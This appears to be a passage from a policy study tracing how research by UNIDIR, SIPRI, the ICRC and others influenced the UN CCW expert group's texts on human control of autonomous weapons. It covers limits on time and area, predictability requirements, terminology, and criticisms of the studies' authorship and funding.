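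Gill did not learn of the "touch points" between people and machines at the round table, because he had summed them up two months earlier. The workshop Gjorgjinski attended was about "practical elements of human control", and two months later the GGE called for further work on "elements of control and judgement". He may have brought the idea back to Geneva. But as chair he would have heard such phrases from many people, and the ICRC had already sent governments a paper called *The Element of Human Control* in November 2018.

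The circle of experts was also small. The organisers of the CCW's technical session in 2014 had asked Raja Chatila to help open it, and he was in Stockholm in 2019. Martin Hagström, who had spoken at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, was there too. People who meet this often pass on ideas in conversation, which makes it hard to tell later who got an idea from whom.

Some authors also worked for organisations that took part in the talks, as Neil Davison and Netta Goussac did for the ICRC. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the delegates' primer with Scharre and others, later became director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in the US Defense Department and could have taken CNAS's ideas there. But the 2015 papers resemble the 2012 directive because the think tank borrowed from the government, as Horowitz and Scharre's list of the directive's design rules shows.

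### Where the limits on time and area came from

Limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate are a good test of the studies' influence. They first appeared in an agreed GGE text in 2023, and by then governments, lawyers, NGOs and researchers had all proposed similar limits.

Bode (2023) argues in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that the ways armed forces design, train for and operate weapons with autonomous technologies have already shaped how states think about human control. Operators of the British Brimstone missile, for example, could confine its search to a designated area years before anyone in Geneva discussed such limits. If researchers and officials both described these practices, their texts would resemble each other even if neither group had read the other's.

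NGOs were pressing the CCW at the same time. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer describe a global coalition that ran a joint campaign for a prohibition. The NGOs' influence is difficult to separate from that of the studies because specialists used NGO papers and the studies together. In his discussion of regulation in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer cited Article 36, iPRAW and the SIPRI–ICRC report in a single footnote.

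| Possible source | What it explains about the limits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Mine law | Why a time limit seemed normal in the CCW, above all for weapons that nobody supervises | The limit on area, since a mine does not travel in search of a target |
| American doctrine | Why the United States could accept a time limit, having had one since 2012 | The limit on area, and why other governments wanted either |
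| Military practice | Why both limits seemed feasible | Why states wanted to write them down |
| NGOs | Why time and area belong together: a commander knows less about an attack if the search is longer or wider | Why the GGE agreed on limits when most of the campaign wanted a ban |
| The ICRC in the talks | The headings under which the GGE listed the limits | Why governments that opposed new rules agreed |
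| Studies by UNIDIR, SIPRI and the ICRC | Why the limits help a user to foresee the weapon's effects | The GGE's choice of words |

The GGE's 2023 report used almost exactly the four headings from the ICRC's 2021 position, whereas Boulanin and colleagues wrote of "temporal and spatial limits". The list therefore almost certainly came directly from the ICRC's position, which the ICRC could defend at the GGE's meetings.

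The SIPRI–ICRC report probably made little difference to this list. The ICRC had proposed limits on time and space in 2018, before the Stockholm workshop, and the GGE would probably have agreed on much the same words without the report. The report may have had more influence on the draft of December 2025, which stated a purpose for the limits, though UNIDIR had already linked limits to predictability in 2014.

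Mine law, doctrine and practice best explain why governments did not object to the limits. Many already applied such limits or had accepted them for other weapons, and the 2023 report required the limits only "where necessary".

The predictability requirements had a different history. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), an earlier rolling text had asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The Chair's later text omitted this, and in January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked him to restore it. By July the draft again included a similar requirement, but the GGE dropped it in September.

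The order of events fits the view that NGOs, or governments that agreed with them, could get an idea into the Chair's draft. Keeping it there was harder. Researchers, the ICRC and NGOs had all argued for predictability, as they had for limits on time and area, but some governments did not recognise the terms as part of existing law. Expert support was much the same for both ideas, so it cannot explain why the limits stayed in the draft and predictability did not.

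### Words, distinctions and options

The studies supplied different things, and the evidence that governments took them up varies a great deal.

| Study | Main contribution | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR, 2014 | Distinction between control over the weapon, its critical functions and the attack | Resemblance: in 2026 delegations argued over whether "control" meant control of the weapon itself |
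| CNAS, 2015 | Option of treating informed decisions, testing and training as control | Resemblance, but the American directive is a likelier source for testing and training |
| ICRC, 2014–2019 | The words "critical functions" | The Chair used the term in titles, and delegations discussed the ICRC's wording |
| iPRAW, 2018–2019 | Distinction between control by design and control in use | Brazil used both terms in 2019 |
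| SIPRI–ICRC, 2020 | Options: three types of control measure | The chair's summary for 2020 has a similar classification, as specialists at SIPRI and UNIDIR noted |
| SIPRI, 2021 | Option of making every action traceable to a person | Resemblance: a requirement of traceability was in the July 2026 draft, but not in the final text |

The ICRC has the strongest claim to have supplied wording. Unlike the research institutes, it could speak in the debate, offer a draft sentence and answer objections the same day. The classification in the SIPRI–ICRC report has the next strongest claim, although SIPRI, which says that states received it well, is an interested party.

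UNIDIR's distinction between the weapon and the attack may have mattered more than the table suggests. Israel's 2026 objection to the phrase "human judgment and control", for example, depends on it. But a competent lawyer could draw it without UNIDIR's help, and after 12 years nobody is likely to remember where they first heard it.

A search for matching words may also miss the studies' most important effect. Berenike Prem argued in *Governing through Anticipatory Norms* (2022) that rules for a future technology depend on someone producing knowledge about it and creating a demand for preventive action. In her account, UNIDIR may have helped more by making autonomous weapons seem less like science fiction than it could have by presenting futuristic scenarios. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva mentions uncertainty about whether autonomous weapons exist at all, which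 such work has to overcome. CNAS and the ICRC addressed this uncertainty by describing guns and missiles already in service.

Prem's explanation is plausible for the early years, when France and the United States thought it premature even to define autonomous weapons. It is hard to test, because governments would have learned about these weapons from their own armed forces and the news anyway. At most, the studies probably helped delegations understand the subject sooner, especially those without their own specialists.

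### Objections to the studies as a group

All the project money in the funding table came from western Europe and the United States, and so did most of the authors. Williams argues that this kind of debate relies on a narrow idea of the human who is supposed to be in control, a rational individual in the Western philosophical tradition. He says the debate leaves out the knowledge of people who live where armed forces are most likely to use autonomous weapons, some of whom have long experience of drones. He criticizes both opponents and supporters of the weapons for this.

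Lewis's example from Kunar, where soldiers mistook girls cutting grass for men, gives the objection some practical support. Someone from the valley might have recognised what the girls were doing. Engineers who write target profiles without such local knowledge could build the same mistake into a weapon. "Understanding the environment", one of the measures in the SIPRI–ICRC report, would then be less useful than it seems.

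Defenders can reply that a wider range of people took part in the discussions than wrote the studies. UNIDIR's table-top exercises included experts from 75 countries, Gill chaired the GGE, and Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru were among the 42 governments that endorsed the rolling text as a basis for negotiations. In 2026 a sponsorship programme brought ten delegates to a session, with money from China and the Philippines as well as Australia, Germany, Slovenia and the Netherlands, according to a United Nations transcript.

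This answers a complaint about who took part, but not Williams's concern about which kinds of knowledge count. Diplomats from different countries may share the same legal training and ask the same questions. The objection also matters for small delegations. *Strained missions*, a study of small states from the Global South in the CCW, finds that they face particular challenges in these talks. Delegations with the fewest experts of their own probably rely most on outside papers, so a narrow range of authors would affect them more than it affects the United States or Russia.

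Another objection is that the studies shifted attention from prohibition to management. Williams cites Schwarz's earlier argument that a technocratic and managerial approach to autonomous weapons stifles political debate. Delegates who spend a week discussing interfaces and search areas have less time to discuss whether the weapon should exist. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch complained of a similar imbalance in the rolling text, which contained positive obligations on human judgement and control but did not make clear that weapons lacking such judgement and control should be prohibited.

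However, the choice of forum had much to do with this. UNIDIR observed in 2017 that the earliest discussions had been about human rights, and that placing the subject in the CCW had made it mainly a question of IHL. In that framing, a weapon faces no legal obstacle once its developers can prove that it meets the legal standards. The CCW's consensus rule also let opponents of a ban block it, whatever the studies found. Detailed work on control did not stop the ICRC from recommending two prohibitions in 2021, which it had reached partly by asking which weapons users could not adequately control.

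The objection is more justified against the SIPRI–ICRC report, whose recommendations committed governments to no new rule. A government can use such a report to appear constructive while it opposes a treaty. But the same government could easily have ignored a report that demanded a ban, so the push for prohibition would probably have fared no better without the practical studies.

Critics may also suspect that sponsors commissioned the answers they wanted. Dutch ministries paid for Ekelhof's research, whose conclusion resembled the Dutch policy of the "wider loop". The Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland repeatedly funded SIPRI's work on the subject, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had disliked the results.

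Yet the studies' findings did not always match their funders' views. The ICRC criticized the wider loop in March 2019, and three months later it co-hosted the Stockholm workshop with Dutch funding. Boulanin and colleagues then sided with the ICRC on the wider loop. UNIDIR found faults in the Dutch and Swiss definitions in 2017, although both governments had funded its earlier work.

Sponsors probably influence a study's questions more than its answers. A government that pays for a project on the practical elements of human control will receive a report on practical elements, even if the researchers are independent. People who wanted to study whether anyone should be allowed to use algorithms to target human beings, or how Afghan villagers would judge a commander's "reasonable certainty", had to find another sponsor.
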